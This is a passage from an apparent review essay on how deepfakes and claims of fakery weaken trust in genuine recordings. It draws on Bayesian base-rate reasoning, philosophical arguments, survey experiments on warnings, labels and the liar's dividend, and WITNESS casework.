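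If nine in ten images were genuine, these rates would mean that 66% of the images flagged by at least one detector were genuine, compared with 38% of those flagged by the most accurate single detector and 18% of those flagged by at least two detectors. The detectors' mistakes were not fully independent, because at least two detectors wrongly flagged the same photograph in 33 cases, when about 19 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The photographs were also much older than the fakes, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. Ali did not test whether one detector with a stricter cut-off would do as well as requiring two to agree.

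Some legal systems require corroboration. Ali notes that under Scots law, one witness's testimony cannot prove a crucial fact in a criminal case without evidence from a second independent source.

### Fallis on information and Rini on honesty

Much of the philosophical debate about what fakes do to genuine recordings fits the same arithmetic. Fallis (2020) argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. His measure is also a likelihood ratio. A video carries information that an event happened if such a video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not, and the higher that ratio, the more information it carries.

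This ratio depends on how likely anyone is to make a fake, as well as on how well the person judging the video can spot one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's delivery robot injured somebody this week. If it did, there is a 20% chance that a convincing video will appear. If it did not, the chance of a convincing video is 0.01% when faking one takes a film studio and 1% when anybody can do it. Easy forgery therefore cuts the ratio from 2,000 (20% divided by 0.01%) to 20 (20% divided by 1%), and the chance that the injury happened, given the video, falls from 95% to 17%. A bystander's genuine recording would be much weaker evidence when anybody can make a fake, even though the recording itself would be identical.

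*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the idea with an example Fallis took from biology. The harmless king snake looks like the venomous coral snake, so where both live, the colouring is a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. This doesn't affect an expert who can tell the two species apart. In an interview with Northeastern University, where he teaches, Fallis distinguished between causing false beliefs, preventing true ones and leaving people with true beliefs they aren't justified in holding. The last is easy to overlook. For example, if half the videos on a feed are fake, someone who believes a genuine one is right partly by luck.

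Recordings can correct false testimony after the fact. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argued that recordings have a more important effect before anyone speaks. People who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, which gives even dishonest people a reason to be accurate. That reason weakens if a speaker can dismiss any recording as a deepfake.

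In the model, this would lower the base rate. More people would make false statements, so a smaller share of reports would be true, even if nobody forged a video. Rini described these predictions as speculative and did not try to measure the effect.

Rini also explained how corroboration can weaken when forgery becomes easy. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles that showed him doing it. Two recordings corroborate each other only if the same person is unlikely to have made both, and the second recording was strong evidence because hardly anyone could have faked matching footage so quickly. If a second recording turns up for 80% of true reports and 5% of invented ones, then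 with a base rate of 50%, it raises the chance that an accepted report is genuine from 61% to 96%. If forgers can supply a matching second video for 60% of invented reports, the second recording raises that chance only to 67%.

Rini limited the argument to public events, which excludes many AI incidents, such as an agent breaking into a server. The chance that an employee will leak the logs, or that the victim has its own records, discourages a company from giving a false account of such a break-in. People never trusted screenshots of chats as much as video, so AI forgery can reduce trust in them less.

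### Trust in the people behind the recording

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that viewers who trusted recordings always relied also on the people who made, edited and published them, and on the rules against deception that those people enforced on one another. Similarly, someone who trusts a thermometer is trusting that others designed and maintained it properly.

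The history of photography supports this reply. In 1869, after the photographer William Mumler sold pictures of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris revolutionaries onto actors' bodies and sold the results as photographs of their crimes. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. Newspapers routinely retouched their pictures until press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and "faker" became an insult. Trust in news photographs grew because the profession changed its rules, even though there was no reliable way to detect fakes.

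Habgood-Coote considers the damage from deepfakes a matter of degree. Rini sees a change in kind, in which watching a video stops being like seeing the event and becomes more like taking somebody's word for it. A recording's value as evidence falls gradually as the share of fakes grows, which fits Habgood-Coote's view better. But the loss can still be large. If the base rate of genuine reports falls from 90% to 10%, a report that looks genuine goes from almost certainly true to probably false.

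Habgood-Coote also suggests that different people's testimony can serve as a check, so society may not need recordings as a final authority. The corroboration example supports this, because the organisation's search of its own records provided far more evidence than a look at the report did, and it did not need a video. However, the witnesses must be independent.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry but doubt that the threat is serious. They draw on research showing that animal signals tend to stay reliable when sender and receiver want the same thing, when the signal is physically hard to fake, when faking takes more resources than honesty, or when cheats are punished. They argue that photographs and videos have all of these protections to some extent.

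The argument that convincing fakes are hard to make is much weaker than it used to be. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that a convincing deepfake took editing skill, a lot of time and plenty of footage of the target, and Habgood-Coote could still describe most deepfakes as "superbly janky". By 2026, an open-source model could make a video in minutes. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledged that viewers might respond to photographs differently if fakes became as easy to make as honest pictures. The threat of punishment still deters press photographers with careers to lose, but not people posting anonymously. The two sides in many disputes over AI incidents also lack shared interests, because one wants compensation and the other wants to protect its product.

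Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that forgers need people to trust images. If fakes became so common that nobody believed any picture, forging one would be pointless, so the mix of honest and fake images should stabilize. This is plausible for a fraudster who needs a victim to believe a fake invoice. It doesn't apply to some governments and propagandists, who, as Rini points out, flood the public with conflicting fakes so that people stop trusting any source.

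### Which base rate to use

Nobody has measured the base rate for reports of AI incidents, and a single figure would be of little use because the rate can vary widely between sources. Suppose 99% of the pictures on a careful news site are genuine, compared with 30% on an anonymous feed. If the judge who accepts 70% of genuine pictures and 45% of fakes thinks a picture looks genuine, the chance that it is genuine is 99.4% on the news site and 40% on the feed. Even a picture that the judge thinks looks fake has a 98% chance of being genuine if it is on the news site.

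How much fakes weaken genuine evidence depends on the subject as well as the place. Harris argues that the threat to knowledge depends on how likely convincing fakes of a relevant kind are in a particular setting, and so on who can make them and who has a reason to. Most deepfakes have been pornographic, and they are little evidence of whether a video of a politician's speech is genuine. A clip of a politician using a slur is more doubtful than one of the same politician saying a platitude, because few people would bother to fake the platitude. By the same reasoning, a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to build a bomb deserves more checking than one of it getting a recipe wrong. This is a problem for genuine warnings, because the most alarming ones are also the most tempting to fake.

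The judge in the worked examples sees only the item, but real readers also consider who posted it, whether the story makes sense and what the accused company has said. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that whether people believe a fake does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. Readers can account for the source by choosing a suitable base rate, but they should count it only once. Someone who starts from the 99% figure because a careful newspaper published a picture cannot then treat the fact that the newspaper published it as corroboration.

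The share of genuine pictures among disputed ones can differ from the share on the site where they appeared. People rarely dispute a picture unless something already seems wrong with it, so the share among disputed pictures may be much lower. An accused company can also dispute a genuine picture, which raises the share.

The examples hold the judge's acceptance rates fixed as fakes become more common. Real people may become warier as they see more fakes or hear more about them, and would then reject more genuine material even on sites where almost nothing is forged.

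## Whether seeing fakes, or being warned of them, makes people doubt genuine material

Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether watching a fake or reading a warning about fakes makes people doubt genuine material more, even when nobody disputes a particular recording. As with training, people may get better at telling genuine items from fakes, or they may just answer "fake" more often. To distinguish between these effects, an experiment needs to include genuine items as well as fakes.

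### Seeing a fake

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, insults Donald Trump. Two were short clips that ended with the insult. The third was the full video, which goes on to show Peele doing the voice and warns viewers about deepfakes. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, between 15% and 17% of each group said yes, so the clips fooled no more people than the full video. But about 36% of those who saw a clip answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

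Unsure participants also reported less trust in news on social media, and Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes lower trust by creating uncertainty. The estimated effect was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The researchers also had to assume that uncertainty caused the lower trust, because they could randomly assign people to videos but not to feeling unsure. Every participant saw a deepfake and nobody judged a genuine video, so the experiment can't show whether seeing fakes makes people doubt real footage.

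In a later experiment with 951 Germans, people rated media as less credible after learning that a recording they had just seen or heard was fake. This happened with audio, ordinary video and 360-degree video, while the control group's ratings did not fall. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) looked at short-video feeds, where synthetic and genuine clips follow each other quickly, and reported that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. This is early evidence, published as an extended conference abstract.

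### Being told that fakes exist

The evidence on warnings is stronger. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also read a warning, placed above the video, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

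All participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell the videos apart. Participants who saw no warning couldn't tell them apart either.

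In their second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. They analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew his party and so had some reason to find the clip surprising. The same warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. Warned participants were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, although the warning gave no reason to doubt this particular video.

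The warning appeared directly above the video, so it probably affected viewers more than an article read a week earlier would have. Ternovski and colleagues also cautioned that other ways of informing people about deepfakes might not have the same effect.

Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of messages, about misinformation in general, on 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated three true and two false claims on a four-point scale. In the United States, five of the six kinds of message lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the two kinds of fact-check widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. In Poland, none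 of the messages widened this gap, and news coverage without context narrowed it. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

News coverage without context lowered Americans' ratings of false claims by 0.14 points and of true claims by 0.13. How much harm this does depends on what share of the claims people see is true. If nine in ten are true, nearly 90% of the lost belief will be in true claims.

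Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern with a warning about generative AI. They showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. All participants then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made, had really happened. People who had seen the video gave nearly four more "fake" answers in every hundred (an odds ratio of 1.16), and the increase did not differ significantly between genuine and AI-made items. A third group watched a video about making art with AI, and their answers fell between those of the other two groups without differing significantly from either.

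Sensitivity was almost the same in people who saw the disinformation video (d′ = 0.14) and those who saw none (d′ = 0.12). Response bias moved towards "fake", from a c of −0.07 to −0.22, but not by a statistically significant amount. The rise in "fake" answers was significant, but the calculation treated each person's eight answers as independent, which tends to make small differences look more certain than they are. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the earlier finding that warnings don't improve judgement than for the finding that they cause doubt.

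In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, each reader took one of two picture quizzes. One asked which pictures AI had made, and readers got only 28% of the answers right. The other asked which countries the pictures came from. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations but lowered trust in news outlets and social networks by only 0.05. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell slightly.

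Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website about 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, subscribers in this group were about a third less likely to have cancelled. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as its competitors get worse, even if people trust it a little less. The result suggests that some people respond to doubt by looking for a better source. But nearly all the participants were subscribers, so it may not apply to people who get their news from social media. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper.

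A single warning may not have a lasting effect. In the American part of Hoes and colleagues' experiment, the effects had disappeared a week later. Campante and colleagues surveyed 1,683 people in February 2026 and found no remaining effect of the quiz on concern about misinformation. Repeated warnings might still add up, which Tulin and colleagues suggest is why even participants who saw no video leaned slightly towards "fake", although their lean was too small to distinguish from zero.

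There is better evidence that people doubt true news too readily, whatever the cause. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. In many deepfake studies, people instead lean towards judging material genuine, perhaps because a headline is easier to doubt than a face.

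### Labels on individual items

An "AI-generated" label is a warning about one item. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on such labels with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how accurate headlines were or how willing they would be to share them, on six-point scales. In the first experiment, labelling AI-written headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the labels did not help people tell them apart. Putting the label on human-written headlines lowered ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points. Without labels, people had rated the AI-written versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

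The labels had no significant effect on belief in unlabelled headlines or on trust in the news. In the second experiment, much of the doubt about labelled headlines came from what people took the label to mean. Without an explanation, they assumed that AI had written the whole article. When they read that AI had only improved a journalist's wording, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, the label no longer made a significant difference. An employee who uses a chatbot to tidy up a true account of an AI incident could lose credibility because of a label that is accurate but vague.

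Labels that said "false" worked better. They lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points and had no significant effect on true headlines, which carried no label. But somebody has to establish that a report is false before labelling it, and a new report of an AI incident may spread widely before anyone can.

Labels may matter less when a message makes an argument. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average. Whether a label attributed the messages to AI or to a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels.

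### Whether the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They thought people may not see more false content just because more exists, since most people see little misinformation and those who want it can already find plenty. They also doubted that personalized messages would have large effects, or that more realistic fakes would be much more persuasive, given that crude fakes and genuine pictures with false captions already work.

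According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, researchers surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020 and found little evidence that deepfake videos had a unique ability to fool voters. People were more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, the short clips also deceived no more people than the full video did.

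But these experiments used deepfakes from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what current video generators can do. Figures for the average person's news are also a poor guide to the first hours after an alarming report, when there may be few reliable accounts to read. Tulin and colleagues accept that more scepticism may be appropriate in a crisis, when misinformation is more common.

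Their main reply is that knowing what AI can do makes people doubt the news even if hardly anyone uses it to deceive them. That knowledge is widespread. *Don't Panic Yet*, an assessment of claims about generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. Simon, Altay and Mercier could be right that fakes deceive few people, and doubt could still be a problem. Wariness does most harm where fakes are rare, so their argument is a good reason to avoid alarming the public, but it doesn't give us reason to expect people to believe true warnings.

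### Lessons that improve judgement

Many tests of media literacy lessons compare people's ratings of true and false news and count a wider gap as success. Altay and Pfänder object that this measure mixes sensitivity (how well people tell true from false) with response bias (how readily they accept items in general). For example, a very trusting person with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.65 might accept 90% of true items and 74% of false ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the same person becomes warier and accepts 70% of true items and 45% of false ones, the gap grows to 25 points, although d′ hasn't changed.

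The dispute matters most for *inoculation*, in which people learn about common manipulation tricks from a game or short video before they encounter them. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20. General suspicion would not explain the increased belief in real information. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation made people better at telling true from false information, with no increase in response bias (a general lean towards belief or disbelief). Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the 2026 paper a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis,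 which covered only eight studies.

However, another analysis, using individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found instead that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false but no better at telling true from false. Both analyses are large and separate sensitivity from bias, so the question remains open. Even if inoculation works for news, learning to notice emotional language or a false expert would be little help with a forged chat log that contains neither.

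In a study of ways to teach people about deepfakes, both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting AI-generated video and audio of politicians, according to an article by one of the researchers in The Conway Daily Sun. But people may have caught more fakes only because they had become more suspicious of all clips, including genuine ones.

Journalists could also tell readers how limited the danger is. In one American experiment, people saw disinformation as more threatening after reading an article that stressed its dangers, and as less threatening after reading a balanced one. Balanced coverage may not be enough to protect belief in true material, though. In Hoes and colleagues' American sample, people who read coverage explaining that misinformation is not widespread still rated true claims 0.13 points lower than the control group did.

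It may work better to teach people what they can trust. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), cited by Tulin and colleagues, found that tips promoting reliable news helped people tell true news from false and raised their trust in traditional media. Such tips could help people believe a genuine warning in an established newspaper, but they would do less for one that an employee posts anonymously, at least until a newspaper picks it up.

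## Dismissing genuine evidence by calling it fake

In those experiments, doubt came from fakes or from warnings about them. People accused of something can also create doubt deliberately by calling a particular recording or report fake. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photographs dating back to 2012, and asked for patience. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) uses both statements to illustrate two ways a false claim of fakery might help the accused.

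Dastis relied on what they call *informational uncertainty*, in which the accused reminds people that anything could be fake. Listeners who want to get the facts right but can't check them become less sure that the event happened, and so think less badly of the accused. Fouts relied on *oppositional rallying*. He said his opponents had released the tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, which gave his supporters someone to blame and a reason to stay loyal. Rallying can work even if nobody changes their mind about the tapes.

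A company accused over an AI incident has no political party supporting it, though some of its customers and investors may welcome a reason to disbelieve the story. The company can create doubt with a single sentence calling the evidence fake.

### The American experiments

Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two of the experiments, 3,467 people instead watched a video clip of about ten seconds. The text version in those experiments was a transcript of the same clip. The researchers cropped out news banners so participants couldn't judge the story by the outlet that reported it.

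In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, and others read one of two statements the researchers had written in the politician's name. One raised uncertainty, and *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), a shorter account of the research, quotes that statement's central line as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other turned attention to the politician's opponents. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician on five-point scales.

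When the scandal was reported in text, the uncertainty claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments, and the rallying claim raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. In the November 2022 repeat, opposition fell from 58% to about 49%.

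The rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the other party, who had no obvious reason to rally. People may have responded to the claim partly because it was a confident denial.

The claims helped the politicians much less when the evidence was on video. In February 2021, neither claim raised support among people who had watched the clip. In November 2022, the uncertainty claim failed again, but the rallying claim raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, the share of people who had never heard of software for faking videos had fallen from 22% to 8%. The second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited people through a different survey company. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these differences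 mattered.

The wording of the politicians' denials may explain part of the gap between text and video. Politicians answering a text report only had to call the story false and misleading, while those answering a video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bigger claim and harder to believe.

### What the politicians gained from

These figures measure support for the accused politician, but the response to a warning depends more on whether people believe it. In three of the experiments, the false claims had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The question was ambiguous, though, because "I believe the story" could refer to the scandal or to the politician's version. The last experiment asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. Among people who saw no response from the politician, 44% thought so, which means more than half did not accept the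 report even when nobody had called it fake. The share fell to 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim, so the false claims reduced belief in the true report by eight or nine percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the existence of fakes, since a denial can win more support than silence even without deepfakes. One experiment, with 2,996 people in October 2021, compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. Much of what looks like a liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also have become more effective because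 people now expect misinformation, but their experiment could not test this.

The researchers had expected false claims to reduce trust in the media as well, but found no significant effect compared with silence. Trust was already low among people who saw no response, at 23% to 33%. Compared with trust after an apology, it was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim and 0.09 lower after a plain denial, likely because an apology confirms that the press got the story right. One false claim seems to damage a particular story more than journalism in general, but the researchers did not test what happens when people hear such claims every week.

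Fact-checking may remove the gain. In an April 2021 experiment, participants who read the uncertainty claim and then a fact-check rejecting it showed almost the same support for the politician as people who had seen no response. However, the claim alone raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, a borderline result, so the fact-check had little to remove. In their shorter account, Schiff and colleagues add that some people do not look for fact-checks or do not trust the organisations that publish them. If a company denies that a harmful chat took place, fact-checkers may also be unable to test the denial without the company's logs.

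The experiments may overstate the effect in ordinary life, because participants read the denial right after learning about the scandal. They may also understate it, because the politicians had left office and the scandals were old. Current leaders have more devoted followers and can repeat a denial for weeks.

### Whether video still protects a true report

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, psychologists at the University of Würzburg, thought it too early to conclude that false claims of fakery don't work against video, because participants had found half of the American clips somewhat familiar, and familiar material is harder to dismiss. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026) reports their experiment from early 2024 with a German sample of 182 people, mostly students. Each participant watched a genuine video in which one of two American state legislators slurred their words,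 and imagined finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

Claiming the video was a deepfake helped both politicians considerably. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one scored 4.39 after calling the video fake and 2.97 after apologising, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. For the first politician, that rating was 4.09 after the apology and 5.21 after the deepfake claim, where 4 meant "undecided". The average participant was therefore undecided about whether the video was real even after an apology that acknowledged it.

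The apology makes the result hard to compare with the American video experiments, which compared denial with silence. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation, and this probably lowers ratings by itself. In an exploratory analysis, Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain came from people believing that the video was manipulated. The harm done by confessing is an obvious possible source of the rest. The experiment shows that a liar can do better than an honest politician even when there is a video, but it can't show that calling a video fake works better than ignoring it.

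Two other studies compared people who saw a false claim about a genuine video with people who saw no claim. Neither study attributed the claim to the person accused. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), 788 Dutch adults watched a genuine speech by Frans Timmermans about the European Union's climate policy. Some also read a fabricated fact-check. One version described the speech as inaccurate, and the other called it a deepfake that "the climate lobby" had made to hide the truth.

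Calling the speech a deepfake lowered its credibility about as much as calling it inaccurate, even though participants found the deepfake accusation less believable. Both effects were still there three days later. A fact-check that people first saw three days after the speech also lowered its credibility, so a false claim does not have to come quickly to do damage. Support for the climate policy did not change. The loss of credibility was greatest among people who considered climate change urgent, perhaps because the others trusted the speech less to begin with.

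Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, mainly studied fakes, but they also put false deepfake warnings on genuine recordings. In April 2023 they showed Americans a video in which an actor, playing a local official, admitted taking a bribe. Without a warning, 89.7% judged the official guilty based on the video, compared with 65.8% of those who were falsely warned that somebody had identified it as a deepfake. In September 2024 they repeated the test in Britain with an actor playing a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the accompanying drop in average ratings of guilt could be due to chance. Each group contained between 38 and 60 people, so the difference between the two results may be smaller than it looks.

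A video can also influence people who think it is fake. In an earlier experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, 52 people watched a deepfake of the bribery confession, read a correct warning and agreed that the video was fake. Even so, 28 of them judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. If genuine footage keeps its influence in the same way, calling it fake won't fully clear the accused. But the official was fictional, and some participants may have been judging him as a character in a story.

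| Experiment | Data collected | Who called the genuine video fake | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, first video test | February 2021 | The politician | No response | No significant gain in support |
| Hameleers and Marquart | By November 2022 | A fabricated fact-check | No fact-check | Lower credibility for at least three days, same policy support |
| Schiff and colleagues, second video test | November 2022 | The politician | No response | Gain of 0.14 standard deviations from rallying, none from uncertainty |
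| Clark and Lewandowsky, bribery video | April 2023 | A warning before the video | No warning | Guilty judgements based on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8% |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Early 2024 | The politician | Apology | Leadership rating about 1.2 points higher out of 7 |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, influencer video | September 2024 | A warning before the video | No warning | Guilty judgements based on the video fell from 83.3% to 78.9% |

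The experiments measured different things, and their results do not get steadily worse over time. They suggest that video still gives a true report some protection against being dismissed as fake, but not enough to rely on. Falsely claiming that a genuine video is fake can make people doubt it, especially if the claim seems to come from a third party. It is less clear that the person in the video benefits from this doubt.

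All the data predate the video generators of 2025. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) report a sharp rise in suspected AI videos that year, especially after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2. A politician who called a video fake in 2021 was asking people to believe in an elaborate forgery. The same claim is much more plausible now, so the protection is probably weaker than these experiments suggest, though they can't show by how much.

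The loss may matter less for AI incidents than for politics, because the evidence is usually a screenshot or a written account, and the American experiments found that false claims worked fairly reliably against text even in 2021. A warning in a well-known newspaper might hold up better than the texts in those experiments, because those texts didn't name an outlet.

### A denial that failed

Outside experiments, people know something about the person making the denial. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement saying that AI had generated a leaked recording in which he and two others gave controversial views of the country's 2018 revolution. He argued that voice samples were easy to find and that software could now imitate even the dead. Investigations found that the recording was authentic.

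In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% expressed trust. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording seemed too complicated for AI. One commenter pointed to the three speakers, the sound of a GPS device in the background and a moment when two voices overlapped. Others referred to inside jokes and local slang, called on Ardol to stand by his words or mentioned his reputation.

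Mohamed also studied an actual deepfake, an audio recording from March 2024 in which Sudan's army chief appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust, but only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. Many commenters distrusted the Israeli presenter who had posted the recording, and some accepted it as real but defended what they thought the general had said. Sudanese users reached the right answer in both cases, largely by relying on people they already trusted. That would be a poor safeguard if a popular person denied a genuine recording.

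The most-liked comments on a political post come from people who care enough to write, so they cannot be taken as representative of Sudanese opinion. The commenters' best technical argument against Ardol was that the AI of 2023 could not produce overlapping voices, and that argument would be weaker against someone making the same denial today.

Bayes' rule supports the point made by the commenters who mentioned his reputation. A denial is evidence of fakery only if people deny fakes more often than they deny genuine recordings. Suppose the people shown in recordings deny 90% of the fakes and 60% of the genuine ones. A denial then multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, so a recording with a 50% chance of being genuine drops to 40%. If they also deny 90% of the genuine ones, a denial should leave the chance at 50%. The more often liars call genuine evidence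 fake, the less weight people should give a denial, which also hurts innocent people targeted by deepfakes.

### How often genuine material comes under suspicion

The best-known figure comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has forensic experts examine disputed files. WITNESS (2026) reports that a third of the force's cases involve the liar's dividend or "plausible deniability", in which people flatly deny that an event occurred and leave human rights and humanitarian workers to prove that it did. The share of files that are genuine may differ, because the experts can't settle every case.

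The figure is also a poor measure of how often people doubt genuine footage in general. The Force examines material that somebody already suspects of being AI-made, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, and WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, an invitation to new members, says that the Force takes "some of the most difficult deepfake cases and claims of deepfakes". Journalists and fact-checkers have no reason to send in a recording that everyone accepts, or a denial that they can disprove themselves. The one-third figure is best read as evidence that false or unproven claims of fakery take up a lot of experts' time.

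Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* reports three of the Force's audio cases, as described by Sam Gregory of WITNESS. In one, a recording of a politician calling voters gullible and encouraging lying to them proved to be real. In another, a politician dismissed several recordings as AI-generated, but they were also real. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for the bombing of civilians, and the experts could not establish whether it was genuine.

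Proving that a recording is genuine is harder than finding a flaw in a fake. Wojciak and anlen, who work at WITNESS, point out that a detector may find no sign of AI in a recording of a human impersonator. So when a call surfaced in which a Georgian cleric seemed to withdraw support for protesters, fact-checkers had to ask both whether the voice was synthetic and whether it was the cleric's. Confirming that a recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, was authentic required help from a linguist and native Spanish speaker, who examined the rhythm and grammar of his speech.

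Genuine footage can also reach the experts in poor condition. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Somebody had filmed it from a monitor playing security-camera footage, so the file lacked the original metadata and much of the fine detail that detectors use. Many detectors also look for faces, so they are of little use for footage of explosions. In another case, a tool flagged a video from a court case against Georgian protesters as AI-made because it contained blurred areas and a red circle, which an editor had added to draw attention to part of the scene. Anyone who wanted to dismiss that video could have cited the tool's result.

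Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic content as AI-made is increasing even faster than AI manipulation. They give no counts and see only the cases that reach them, but the Force's experts are well placed to notice such a change.

Bystanders and opponents also falsely claim that genuine evidence is fake. Hameleers and Marquart describe a genuine 2022 video of Vladimir Putin in which his hand seemed to glitch as it moved towards a microphone. Supporters of Ukraine called it a deepfake, a claim that did not benefit Putin. Sometimes the person in the video needs viewers to believe it. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped prompt an unsuccessful military coup. A video meant to show that a leader is well fails if viewers decide it is synthetic, and they can raise the same objection to a second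 video.

### Claims that work without persuading anyone

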